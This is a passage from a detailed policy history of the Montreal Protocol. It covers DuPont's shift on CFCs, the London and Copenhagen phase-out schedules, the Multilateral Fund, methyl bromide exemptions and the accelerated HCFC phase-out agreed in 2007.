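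That result depended partly on the assumption that uncontrolled methyl chloroform would grow by 3 per cent a year until 2050, to more than six times its starting level. Nobody could know whether demand would rise that much. Methyl chloroform also lasts only about six years in the air, so governments could have waited longer to act on it than on CFCs.

The arithmetic for one gas doesn't strictly require a 100 per cent cut either. In the example, a 95 per cent cut would eventually shrink the stock to a quarter of its size. But other gases also added chlorine to the atmosphere. In the fourth scenario, HCFCs took half of what the CFC market would have been, and chlorine in 2050 was still above its 1989 level with no CFCs produced. Any remaining CFC production, or production in countries outside the treaty, would have added more. Prather and Watson (1990), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion and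 future levels of atmospheric chlorine and bromine*, calculated that chlorine would return to its level before the ozone hole only under stricter rules than governments were then proposing.

Forecasts of ozone loss worsened considerably after the negotiations. Before Montreal, modellers advising UNEP had calculated that a true global freeze on the main CFCs and halons would keep ozone loss below 2 per cent by 2050. In 1989 the forecast under the treaty's much tougher limits was a loss of 4 to 12 per cent at high latitudes, even without the reactions on polar clouds. Part of the gap arose because the earlier calculation assumed that every country joined the freeze, while the later one allowed for growth in developing countries' use and in uncontrolled chemicals.

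### DuPont, 1986 to 1991

DuPont was the world's largest CFC maker, with about a quarter of world supply and sales of about $600 million a year. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s and then stopped funding the research, because no customer would pay more for a substitute while cheap CFCs were legal.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing. They found significant ozone loss in almost every case and advised the company to support a limit at current levels, and its managers agreed. In a statement that September, DuPont called for a worldwide limit on emissions under the Vienna Convention and said that substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years, given "the necessary incentives". It still saw no immediate hazard from CFCs, but argued for a limit because scientists could not yet specify a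 safe rate of growth.

At the time, DuPont backed the Montreal treaty but opposed going further. In February 1988 three senators asked it to stop making CFCs, reminding it that it had promised in the 1970s to do so if research showed they were harmful. Richard Heckert, the chairman, refused on 4 March. Greenpeace's critical case study, *Du Pont*, quotes his letter, in which he wrote that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". The Ozone Trends Panel reported eleven days later, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

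Du Pont did not say when it would stop production. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the company hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years. It also reported that, by Du Pont's own analysis, ozone destruction would more than double over the next century under the Montreal limits.

DuPont said it had followed the science. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. The timing fits that account, and McFarland had been the only industry member of the panel, so the company understood the findings well. But the account comes from the people who made the decision, and they had a reputation to protect.

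Other observers have pointed to profit. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that CFC-11 and CFC-12 had become a poor business. After the American aerosol ban there was too much capacity, and prices barely rose in real terms for over a decade. Substitutes would be harder to make, so they would face few competitors and earn better margins, but they would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. Large producers would gain from a ban, while each of the many buyers would pay only slightly more, since the gas made up little of the price of a refrigerator.

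DuPont's potential gain depended on prices that nobody knew in 1988. The technology panel expected HCFCs and HFCs together to take up to 40 per cent of the old CFC market by 2000, with the rest going to other products and processes. UNEP put the price of the new chemicals at two to five times that of CFCs, while Maxwell and Briscoe cite projections of five to ten times. At a 40 per cent share, those prices imply 0.8 to 2 times the old revenue and 2 to 4 times, respectively. Production costs would also rise. At the time, the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* described the decision as a high-risk race against foreign rivals. Electronics firms, DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC customers, soon switched to cleaning with water or to processes that needed no cleaning, and Congress taxed the windfall from scarcer CFCs.

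Uneven national rules also worried DuPont. Because of the 1978 aerosol ban, American producers had lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market, while European producers kept selling. By 1986 Steed believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted first, and a treaty would at least bind DuPont's competitors. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the company's support for the protocol depended on assurances that European firms would gain no advantage from it. There is much less evidence that DuPont feared lawsuits. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from company officials, do not list liability among its motives. DuPont's old promise to stop production may have mattered more than liability, because senators could quote it in public.

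Profit and fear of American rules explain why DuPont supported a limit in 1986, but not why it reversed its position within three weeks in 1988, since neither the price of substitutes nor the structure of the market changed that month. The panel's findings were new. They persuaded the company's scientists and also made tougher regulation nearly certain, as its managers recognised. It is probably impossible to say which counted for more. Maxwell and Briscoe treat 1986 as the real turning point and 1988 as an acceleration. INSEAD's business-school case *DuPont's Choice* (2026) focuses instead on why the company had not acted in the early 1970s.

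DuPont still opposed earlier dates after 1988. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects failed industry predictions. In October 1991 it set its own deadlines of 1996 for CFCs and 1994 for halons, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). By then it was urging the EPA to speed up too.

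### London and Copenhagen

Governments acted soon after DuPont did. In September 1988 Lee Thomas, head of the EPA, called for a complete phase-out, saying for the first time that countries must go beyond the treaty. At Helsinki in May 1989 the parties declared that they would end CFC use by 2000, though the declaration had no legal force. They made the date binding in London in June 1990 and brought it forward in Copenhagen in November 1992.

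The table gives the dates for developed countries.

| Chemical | Before London | After London (1990) | After Copenhagen (1992) | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five original CFCs | 50 per cent cut from July 1998 | Zero from 2000 | Zero from 1996 | Adjustment both times |
| Three halons | Freeze from 1992 | Zero from 2000 | Zero from 1994 | Adjustment both times |
| Ten other CFCs | No limit | Zero from 2000 | Zero from 1996 | Amendment, then adjustment |
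| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | Zero from 2000 | Zero from 1996 | Amendment, then adjustment |
| Methyl chloroform | No limit | Zero from 2005 | Zero from 1996 | Amendment, then adjustment |

Summaries of these changes often disagree. EPA's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* omits the 1987 halon freeze and dates the halon phase-out to 1996, while the treaty text gives January 1994. It also attributes the new CFC dates to amendments, but the Ozone Secretariat lists adjustments at both meetings. Because adjustments bind every party, the faster CFC and halon schedules applied to all of them, while the limits on the other chemicals applied only to those that ratified the London Amendment.

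Most of the reduction in permitted use was agreed in London. Suppose a developed country used 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1986. The 1987 schedule would have let it use 605,000 tonnes over the ten years from 1995 to 2004. The London schedule lowered that total to 145,000 tonnes by requiring cuts from the 1986 level of 50 per cent from 1995 and 85 per cent from 1997, followed by the phase-out. Under the Copenhagen schedule, the country could use 25,000 tonnes in 1995 and nothing after that, apart from exempted uses.

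The parties' experts had advised in 1989 that developed countries could feasibly cut the original CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000. The first half of the reduction would cost little or nothing, since makers of aerosols and flexible foams could switch cheaply. The last part would be expensive, and a phase-out in much less than ten years would force firms to scrap equipment early. London's date for CFCs stayed close to this advice. The parties were more lenient on methyl chloroform than the experts, who thought a cut of at least 90 per cent feasible by 2000. They were stricter on halons, choosing a phase-out by 2000 when most of the halon experts thought one possible by 2005 and others considered any schedule premature until substitutes existed. They also kept the power to exempt essential uses, and halon recycled from existing extinguishers could supply some of the later demand.

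New measurements came before Copenhagen too. The scientific panel found in its 1991 assessment that northern ozone had declined faster in the 1980s than over the whole period since 1970. That year's Antarctic hole reached a low of 110 Dobson units, 60 per cent below the level of the early 1970s. The assessment projected that chlorine would peak at about 4.1 parts per billion even under the London schedule. Phasing out the chemicals earlier would lower that peak.

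At their meeting in June 1991 the parties told the technology and economics panel to study a phase-out by 1997, a British minister reported to Parliament (Hansard, 1991). In early 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would unilaterally stop producing CFCs by the end of 1995. The end dates for CFCs and halons agreed at Copenhagen were the same years that DuPont had set for itself thirteen months earlier. The treaty therefore did not force DuPont, the largest producer, to move faster than it had planned, but it did bind competitors that had made no such promise.

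Developing countries kept the London schedule with their ten-year delay, which gave them until 2010 to end CFC use. The Copenhagen dates could apply to them only after a later review. The Copenhagen Amendment also set the first limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide.

### Paying for the phase-out

Canada, the United States, Europe and Japan accounted for about 80 per cent of consumption in the late 1980s, and an average person there often used more than ten times as much as one in a developing country. Developing countries argued that they had not caused the problem and should not have to pay to solve it. They had bargaining power because their use was growing quickly, and a phase-out in the rich countries would fail if China and India built their own CFC industries.

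The 1989 experts supported funding for poorer countries. They judged that the world as a whole would gain far more from protecting ozone than it would spend, but that poorer countries could not afford the new technology and the debt crisis had already stretched existing aid. They suggested raising the money through a charge on CFC use or a small percentage of each country's national income. The Helsinki declaration had promised help without setting up a fund.

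The United States was the main obstacle to a new fund. According to Benedick's history, the White House opposed it until mid-June 1990, less than two weeks before the London meeting, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change. That concern is reflected in Article 10 of the amended treaty, under which the funding arrangement is without prejudice to any future arrangements on other environmental issues.

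Under Article 10, the Multilateral Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance in developing countries, meaning the extra cost of doing without the controlled chemicals. The parties drew up a list of eligible costs, such as new equipment, patents and designs, retraining, and the higher running costs of a substitute. Any savings are subtracted. If a refrigerator factory spends $900,000 converting its production line and the new process saves $200,000 in materials, the incremental cost is $700,000. The money must also be additional to other aid, so a donor cannot relabel an existing grant.

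The Fund's Executive Committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. If they cannot agree, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group, so neither group can decide how the money is spent without the other's support. At the World Bank, by contrast, votes depend largely on capital contributed. The Bank is one of four agencies that carry out the Fund's projects, along with UNEP, the UN Development Programme and the UN Industrial Development Organisation. Developed countries contribute according to the scale that sets their UN dues, with the American share capped at a quarter.

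The first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, according to the Multilateral Fund. The parties agreed that it could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined, which is why Los Angeles Times (1990) reported $240 million. Even that three-year total was well under half of DuPont's CFC sales in a single year. The Fund began work on an interim basis in January 1991. At Copenhagen the parties made it permanent from 1993, although the Fund's own timeline, in *The challenge*, gives 1994. The budget for 1994 to 1996 was $510 million.

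Access to technology was harder to settle. Developing countries wanted a guaranteed right to license the new chemicals, many of which only a few large firms knew how to make. Industrial countries rejected compulsory licensing, which suited DuPont. The parties agreed instead to take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes on fair and most favourable conditions. The Fund could pay for licences, but governments did not have to make companies grant them.

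China and India sent delegations to London as non-parties, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. At the June 1991 meeting, China announced that it would join, and the parties raised the interim Fund to $200 million. India joined in June 1992. In the year after London, 17 countries joined, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

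Countries had another reason to join besides money, since Article 4 restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. But those trade rules dated from 1987 and had not been enough to bring in China or India. Both joined only after the parties had created the Fund and amended Article 5 to state that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on payment. The trade rules probably made it more expensive to stay out, and the Fund then made joining affordable.

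## Methyl bromide: a tighter schedule with large exemptions, 1992 to now

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills insects, worms, weeds and fungi. Growers inject it into soil before planting, and port workers fumigate containers, timber and fruit with it so that pests don't cross borders. Millers also used it to kill insects in buildings. The parties first limited it in 1992 and later set an end date of 2005 for developed countries, but they continued to permit thousands of tonnes annually after that date.

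Methyl bromide carries bromine into the stratosphere. Its ozone-depleting potential under the treaty is 0.6, about eleven times that of HCFC-22. It lasts about 0.8 years in the air on average, much less than CFCs do. If the world releases 10,000 tonnes a year, the air holds about 8,000 tonnes of it, whereas the same releases of CFC-11 would build up to 500,000 tonnes. Most of the damage from a delay in cutting methyl bromide therefore happens during the delay, and a cut lowers the amount in the air within a few years. Oceans and plants also give off the gas, so its concentration cannot fall to zero.

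American farmers depended on methyl bromide most. The United States used about 25,500 tonnes in 1991, the baseline year. PAN North America, a group that campaigns against pesticides, says the later American requests for exemptions were mainly for Florida tomato growers and California strawberry growers. One treatment did the work of several other products, so growers who gave it up usually had to combine substitutes.

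### The schedule

The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 froze developed countries' production and consumption of methyl bromide at the 1991 level from January 1995. The parties then tightened the schedule twice by adjustment. At Vienna in 1995 they set a phase-out date of 2010, and at Montreal in 1997 they moved it to 2005 and added interim cuts.

The table shows the share of the 1991 level that a developed country could use under each version, before any exemption.

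| Years | Agreed in 1992 | Agreed in 1995 | Agreed in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–1998 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1999–2000 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 2001–2002 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 2003–2004 | 100% | 75% | 30% |
| 2005–2009 | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| 2010 onwards | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The 1995 schedule would have allowed a country that used 100 tonnes in 1991 to use 750 tonnes in total from 1999 to 2009, and the 1997 schedule cut that to 310 tonnes. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 2002 at its 1995–1998 average, cut it by a fifth in 2005 and end it in 2015.

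### Who decides that a use is critical

Article 2H of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* exempts from the methyl bromide phase-out the amount the parties permit as needed for uses they agree are "critical". According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the parties decided in 1995 to assess whether agriculture would need an exemption. They adopted the test for critical uses, Decision IX/6, in 1997, at the meeting that chose the 2005 phase-out date.

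EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* reproduces the test for a critical use. The nominating government must determine that losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption". It must also determine that users have no alternative that is technically and economically feasible, acceptable for health and the environment, and suited to their crops and circumstances. Governments may permit new production only if existing stocks cannot meet the need, and they must show that research on substitutes is under way.

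In the United States, growers applied to the EPA, and the government decided which requests to send on. The methyl bromide committee of the technology panel (TEAP) then reviewed each nomination and recommended an amount. The committee's members in 2022 came from 14 countries, including the United States, according to TEAP's *MBTOC Interim CUN Recommendations* (2022). The parties made the final decision at their annual meeting, and the EPA issued a rule that allowed the production. A full round took up to three years, so growers who wanted the gas in 2015 had to apply by August 2012, well before they could know what substitutes would be on sale.

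The government applying for an exemption was the first to judge its own farmers' case, using a test that depends partly on cost. But it had to specify a crop, a place and a tonnage, and apply again for any further exemption.

### The American request and the meeting of 2004

For 2005, when the limit fell to zero, the United States asked for exemptions equal to 39 per cent of its baseline. PAN North America reports that American use had already fallen to 30 per cent by 2002, a year before the treaty required it. The request would therefore have let use rise above its 2002 level.

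European governments objected to exemptions above 30 per cent of a country's baseline, the level countries had already reached. The parties could not agree at their regular meeting in Nairobi in November 2003, so they called their first extraordinary meeting, in Montreal in March 2004. There they decided that a country's new production and imports for critical uses in 2005 could not exceed 30 per cent of its baseline, and that users would have to draw anything beyond that from stocks. This compromise gave American growers most of what they wanted and kept new supply from rising.

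The March meeting approved over 12,500 tonnes for all developed countries in 2005, according to Down To Earth (2004), an Indian environmental magazine, and a later meeting in 2004 added over 2,600. The United States received about 9,400 tonnes of the 2005 total, or roughly three-fifths. For 2006 the parties approved over 11,700 tonnes and provisionally approved another 3,000.

EPA published the amounts the United States requested and received, both as a share of the 1991 baseline. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows how much of each request the parties refused.

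| Year | Approved | Requested | Part of the request refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 37% | 39% | 5% |
| 2006 | 32% | 35% | 9% |
| 2007 | 26% | 29% | 10% |
| 2008 | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| 2009 | 16.7% | 19.5% | 14% |
| 2010 | 12.7% | 13.4% | 5% |
| 2011 | 8.1% | 9.4% | 14% |
| 2012 | 4.0% | 4.6% | 13% |
| 2013 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 12% |

The parties never cut a request by more than about a seventh. Nearly all of the decline came from smaller requests, though American officials presumably asked for less partly because they knew the committee would look for substitutes. Ginger, tobacco, golf courses, cocoa beans and pistachios had all dropped off the American *List of Critical Uses* by the 2012 rule. The last entry in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix L to Subpart A of Part 82* is for California strawberry growers in 2015 and 2016.

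The schedule called for the United States to stop in 2005, but its permitted use did not fall back below the 2004 limit until 2007, and it took about twelve years to reach zero. The exemption test may also have slowed the change, since a grower who had not found a substitute had a better claim to an exemption than one who had already paid to switch.

Even with the exemptions, the 1997 schedule allowed less methyl bromide than the 1995 one. From 2005 to 2009, the 1995 schedule would have allowed the United States a total of 250 per cent of a year's baseline, while the exemptions came to about 133 per cent. From 1999 to 2013, the 1997 schedule cut the allowance by a total of 440 per cent of a year's baseline, and the exemptions restored 160 per cent, a little over a third of the cut.

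Defenders of the exemption could also argue that it kept the largest user inside the treaty. Parties cannot opt out of adjustments, so without the clause the United States would have had to choose between cutting off its growers, breaking the limit and withdrawing. The parties also adopted the 2005 date and the exemption test together, and they might well not have agreed on that date without a way to soften it. Both points are inferences, because nobody can show that the United States would have left or that the 1997 meeting would have failed. The decline in exemptions is better supported. By 2024 only Canada still received one, of 3.857 tonnes for strawberry runners, the young plants that nurseries sell to fruit growers.

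UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* records that Canada received 2.85 tonnes for 2025 and promised not to request any for 2026. Canada's pesticide regulator has since cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025). The panel received no nominations in 2026, and TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) counts the phase-out of these uses as complete, at about 62,000 tonnes worldwide over thirty years. A government can still use up to 20 tonnes in an emergency, according to UNEP's *Methyl bromide*.

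### Inhalers and the essential-use exemption

Before methyl bromide, CFCs also got exemptions after their phase-out. When developed countries ended CFC production in 1996, many asthma inhalers still used CFCs to push the medicine into the lungs. Article 2A lets the parties permit production for uses they agree are "essential", and its wording is almost the same as that of the critical-use clause.

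Under a 1992 decision, an essential use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. Under the 1997 test, a critical use need only prevent a significant market disruption. The 1992 test also depended on whether alternatives were economically feasible, but a loss to growers was not a sufficient reason for an exemption until 1997. PAN North America therefore overstates the change when it argues that the parties let economics into the exemptions in 1997, having previously confined them to security and medicine.

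Drug companies also had a clearer way to stop using CFCs in inhalers. They could reformulate a product with another propellant, usually an HFC, and stop requesting CFCs once medical regulators had approved the new version and patients had switched to it. Strawberry growers faced pests and soils that varied by region, so a substitute for methyl bromide that worked on one farm could fail on another. Both kinds of exemption expired unless the parties renewed them, and both eventually fell to zero.

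Governments may again request an essential-use exemption for halon 1301, which developed countries stopped making in 1994. Aircraft still carry it to put out fires in cargo holds and engines, and airlines refill their systems from recycled stock. TEAP expects that stock to run out around 2035, give or take four years. Yet the UN's civil aviation body has withdrawn a rule that barred halon 1301 from the cargo holds of completely new aircraft designs, because possible restrictions on fluorinated chemicals have made the replacement uncertain. TEAP's *Progress of work and emerging issues* (2025) says that aviation is now committing itself to halon 1301 for at least another fifty years. Unless a substitute appears, governments will have to ask for new production, and under the exemption procedure each government is supposed to state its own need. TEAP doubts they can do this for aircraft and has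 suggested that the parties consider changing the procedure.

### Quarantine and pre-shipment

The largest exemption for methyl bromide needs no nomination. Article 2H(6) excludes from the limits any amount a country uses for "quarantine and pre-shipment applications". Quarantine treatments stop particular pests from spreading into places where they are absent or under official control. Exporters apply pre-shipment treatments shortly before departure to meet official requirements that cargo be free of pests. The exemption has no ceiling or end date, and the parties did not require reports on this use until 1999.

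Countries reported using about 8,000 tonnes in this way in 2024, slightly more than in 2023. By ozone-depleting potential, that is equivalent to about 87,000 tonnes of HCFC-22. Developing countries accounted for nearly two-thirds of the use, and India and the United States each used 1,600 to 1,700 tonnes. These figures are uncertain. In November 2025 TEAP told the parties that use in 2024 had risen by about a quarter, to some 10,000 tonnes. Its May 2026 report gives the lower figure and mentions several reporting errors that TEAP had since corrected with the Secretariat, which may explain the difference.

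TEAP estimates that these treatments release 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes a year into the air. Atmospheric methyl bromide fell as the controlled uses ended, but the decline has slowed or stopped since 2019. Some of what remains may come from unreported uses, possibly including those behind unexplained emissions of 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year in China.

What counts as a quarantine use matters, as well as how much methyl bromide is used. The United States is the only party that counts the fumigation of nursery soil as a quarantine use. Everywhere else it was a controlled use, which the parties phased out through the critical-use process. TEAP cites a 2009 estimate of up to 1,476 tonnes a year for the American practice but has no accurate current figure. California's records give some indication of current use. The Los Angeles Times' *A pesticide that has been banned for decades is still showing up*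 (2026) describes a study that found more than 12 million pounds, about 5,400 tonnes, applied across 36 of the state's 58 counties between 2016 and 2023. The four counties with the highest use were mostly rural, and growers there were fumigating soil and nurseries under the exemptions. Los Angeles County, where the ports are, ranked fifth.

The gas is also a local health problem near the ports. A monitor beside a school in Long Beach, downwind of two fumigation sites, recorded an average of 2.1 parts per billion between January 2023 and April 2024, twice the state's threshold for long-term exposure.

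Substitutes exist for much of this use, especially pre-shipment, which makes up about 35 per cent of the total. China cut its use on wooden packaging from about 300 tonnes a year in 2012–2014 to 2 tonnes in 2023 by switching to heat treatment. New Zealand cut its total from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024 by fumigating logs with phosphine in ships' holds, stripping bark and capturing methyl bromide after use. It did so under national air-quality rules, but part of the reduction came from moving fumigation abroad, since some logs are now treated with methyl bromide on arrival in India. Exporters often have little choice. India requires Uruguay to fumigate its logs with methyl bromide before shipping, and a Uruguayan limit would not change that requirement.

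TEAP advises the parties to restrict the exemption to true quarantine pests, for which some countries will probably need the gas for a long time. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *MOP 35 Highlights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 delegates discussed the uses that have alternatives but did not agree on any decision by the end of the week. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023) lists this as one of the few items on a heavy agenda that made no progress. The same meeting approved Canada's 3.857 tonnes and required any developed country that applied in future to prove that it had a research programme. Quarantine and pre-shipment use that year was about 2,000 times Canada's amount.

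The two exemptions have opposite defaults. A critical use ended each year unless the parties agreed to renew it, so a government that wanted the gas had to persuade the others. Quarantine use continues until the parties agree to restrict it, and a few unwilling governments can prevent that by withholding consensus. The default is probably only part of the reason quarantine use has lasted longer. Importing countries' plant-health rules also keep up demand for quarantine treatments, and there was no equivalent for strawberries or tomatoes.

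Supply may shrink before the rule changes. The only American manufacturer has said it will stop making methyl bromide at the end of 2026, and the United States and India together account for over three-quarters of world production. American fumigators could still import the gas from India, Israel, Japan or China, and the treaty does not limit how much they buy for quarantine.

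## The faster phase-out of HCFCs, 1992 to now

While growers were still applying to use methyl bromide, the parties were also trying to end the use of HCFCs, which they had encouraged as replacements for CFCs. Manufacturers sold HCFCs for air conditioners, refrigerators and insulating foam, and the Multilateral Fund paid factories in developing countries to switch to them. The parties first limited HCFCs in 1992, when the switch from CFCs had barely begun.

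### A cap on the substitutes

UNEP's experts had warned in 1989 that heavy use of HCFCs would leave more chlorine in the atmosphere in 2050. Unlimited growth in HCFC use would have cancelled part of the gain from ending CFCs.

HCFCs also do their damage early. HCFC-22 lasts only about twelve years in the air, and its ozone-depleting potential of 0.055 compares its damage with that of CFC-11 over the whole life of each gas. In the first ten years after release, about 57 per cent of HCFC-22 breaks down, compared with 18 per cent of CFC-11, so its potential over that period is about 0.17. The official weighting therefore understates the damage HCFCs did to ozone in the 1990s, when chlorine was near its peak.

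From 1996, the Copenhagen Amendment capped each developed country's HCFC consumption at its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 3.1 per cent of its 1989 CFC consumption. HCFC-22 has 5.5 per cent of the ozone-depleting potential of CFC-11 or CFC-12, so the 3.1 per cent allowed a country to replace a little over half of its CFCs with HCFC-22, tonne for tonne. In 1995 the parties lowered the figure to 2.8 per cent, enough to replace 51 per cent (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). A country that chose HCFC-141b, a foam-making chemical with twice the ozone-depleting potential of HCFC-22, could replace only about a quarter of its CFCs. Countries and firms therefore had a reason to choose HCFCs with lower ozone-depleting potential.

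The formula gave the largest allowances to the countries that had used the most CFCs. Article 2(5 bis) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) partly compensates light users by letting a developed country that consumed no more than 0.25 kilograms of the original CFCs per person in 1989 transfer part of its HCFC allowance to another developed country. Article 2F also requires countries only to "endeavour" to use HCFCs where no better substitute is available, and only in uses that ozone-depleting chemicals already served.

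The cap covered only consumption, which excludes exports, so it did not limit how much HCFC a developed country could make to sell abroad. The Beijing Amendment of 1999 froze each developed country's production from 2004 at the average of its consumption baseline and a production baseline calculated in the same way. A country with a consumption baseline of 1,000 weighted tonnes and a production baseline of 1,400 could make 1,200. It could make another 15 per cent, or 180 tonnes, to meet developing countries' basic needs.

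By September 2007, 178 of the 191 parties had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment, which contained the consumption cap, but only 132 had ratified the Beijing Amendment. Parties had some leverage over the rest, because from 2004 the treaty banned HCFC trade with any state that had not accepted the HCFC limits, including parties to the Protocol.

Developing countries had much longer to phase out HCFCs. In 1995 the parties agreed that these countries would freeze consumption in 2016 at its 2015 level and end it in 2040, and the Beijing Amendment added a matching freeze on production. A developing country that expanded its use before 2015 would therefore have a higher limit until 2040.

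### Rising output and payments for destroying HFC-23

By about 2001, some delegates had noticed that HCFC production in China and India was growing the way CFC production once had. When they suggested an earlier phase-out, developing countries strongly opposed it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007).

A climate policy may have added to the growth. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, developed countries could meet part of their targets by buying credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries. This scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, gave HCFC-22 factories credits for destroying their by-product HFC-23, counting each tonne as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

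If a factory made 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 and 30 tonnes of HFC-23 as a by-product, destroying the HFC-23 would earn 351,000 credits. At $5 each, they would be worth about $1.76 million, or $1,755 per tonne of HCFC-22. The American delegation told the 2007 meeting that destroying the by-product was cheap, so most of this would be profit. The factory would in effect receive a subsidy for making a chemical that another treaty was trying to phase out.

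IISD (2008) describes the 2007 adjustment as a reaction to rising HCFC production in developing countries and links that rise to these payments. But demand was growing too. Kuwait's delegate pointed to how fast Asian cities were growing, and more homes and offices meant more air conditioners. The payments probably explain only part of the increase.

### The climate argument

CFCs and HCFCs are also greenhouse gases, and in 2007 Velders, Andersen, Daniel, Fahey and McFarland estimated how much warming the ozone treaty had prevented. Andersen co-chaired the treaty's technology panel, and McFarland was the DuPont scientist who had sat on the Ozone Trends Panel. Their paper, *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate*, compared actual emissions with those in a world where nobody had discovered the threat to ozone. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Saving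 the Planet by Degrees* (2021), they calculated that yearly emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals would otherwise have reached the equivalent of 15 to 18 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2010, about half of the world's carbon dioxide emissions at the time. They expected the treaty's controls to cut emissions of these chemicals by 8 billion tonnes a year between 1990 and 2010, far more than the Kyoto Protocol's first targets required.

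Most of that benefit came from ending CFCs, so the paper showed that the treaty could slow warming but not how much a faster HCFC phase-out would add. Delegates at the 2007 meeting cited a separate estimate of 18 to 30 billion tonnes in total, up to five times the cuts due in Kyoto's first period.

The climate benefit also depended on what replaced the HCFCs. HCFC-22 warms the climate 1,810 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and HFC-410A, the blend that widely replaced it in air conditioners, warms it 2,088 times as much. If a new machine held and leaked the same weight of gas as the old one, the switch would have spared ozone but increased the warming from the gas itself by 15 per cent. A member of the technology panel's task force told the 2007 meeting that securing the climate benefit would require developing low-warming alternatives early.

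Governments disagreed about whether to address warming through the ozone treaty. The European Community, India and Indonesia said the issue belonged in the UN climate talks. Japan argued that stopping leaks would do as much good as an earlier phase-out. The United States pressed the climate argument hardest, and some delegates said its team had "marching orders" to raise climate change before high-level meetings in Washington and New York. Sceptics suspected that the United States wanted to draw attention away from the UN climate talks.

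### The bargain of September 2007

Countries including Micronesia, Mauritius, Argentina, Brazil, Norway and the United States brought six proposals for an earlier phase-out to the meeting in Montreal. A small group negotiated behind closed doors from Tuesday to Friday. China, the largest producer, had been the main opponent of an earlier phase-out, but it accepted one in return for commitments on funding and access to substitutes.

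Much of the bargaining was over the baseline. The United States proposed 2008–2009, while many developing countries wanted 2009–2010 or later because their use was rising, so a later baseline would be higher. On Friday evening they settled on the average of 2009 and 2010, in exchange for deeper cuts. Those years had not yet happened, so a country could still raise its own limit by using more. An extra 100 weighted tonnes in 2010 would add 50 to the baseline and about 570 to the total the country could use from 2013 to 2029. But countries now had three years to increase their baselines, compared with eight under the old rule.

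UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6* promised "stable and sufficient" funding to meet all the agreed extra costs of the new schedule in developing countries. It also told the Fund's Executive Committee to change its rules on plants built after 1995 and on plants that would have to convert a second time, for instance because the Fund had already paid for their switch from CFCs to HCFCs.

Brazil and Argentina had wanted a legal link between the funding and the phase-out schedule. The parties wrote the cuts into the treaty but promised the funding in a decision that named no sum. Japan had wanted to keep contributions at their existing level. Article 5 of the treaty already gave developing countries some protection if the funding fell short.

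Developing countries also had a reason to want a new obligation. They were due to finish phasing out CFCs in 2010, and some observers feared that donors would stop replenishing the Fund, or merge it into another one, if it had nothing new to pay for. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many developing-country delegates saw the HCFC commitments as a way to keep the funding going. Russia, which had to meet the developed countries' dates without help from the Fund, complained that this would be difficult but did not block the deal.

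The new dates changed little for the European Union. Its own rules already banned the sale and use of newly made HCFCs from January 2010, according to EFCTC, an industry body for fluorocarbon producers. The adjustment became binding on 14 May 2008, less than eight months after the meeting.

### The old and new schedules

The table shows the share of its baseline that a country could consume each year. Under the rules before 2007, a developing country's baseline was to be its 2015 consumption. The developed countries' earlier steps date from the Copenhagen Amendment, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III* (2007) gives the new steps.

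| Years | Developed, old | Developed, new | Developing, old | Developing, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2009 | 65% | 65% | No limit | No limit |
| 2010–2012 | 35% | 25% | No limit | No limit |
| 2013–2014 | 35% | 25% | No limit | 100% |
| 2015 | 10% | 10% | No limit | 90% |
| 2016–2019 | 10% | 10% | 100% | 90% |
| 2020–2024 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 65% |
| 2025–2029 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 32.5% |
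| 2030–2039 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 2.5% on average |
| 2040 onwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a country with a baseline of 1,000 weighted tonnes, the new schedule allows the following consumption.

| Year | Developed country | Developing country |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 tonnes | 900 tonnes |
| 2020 | 5 tonnes, for servicing | 650 tonnes |
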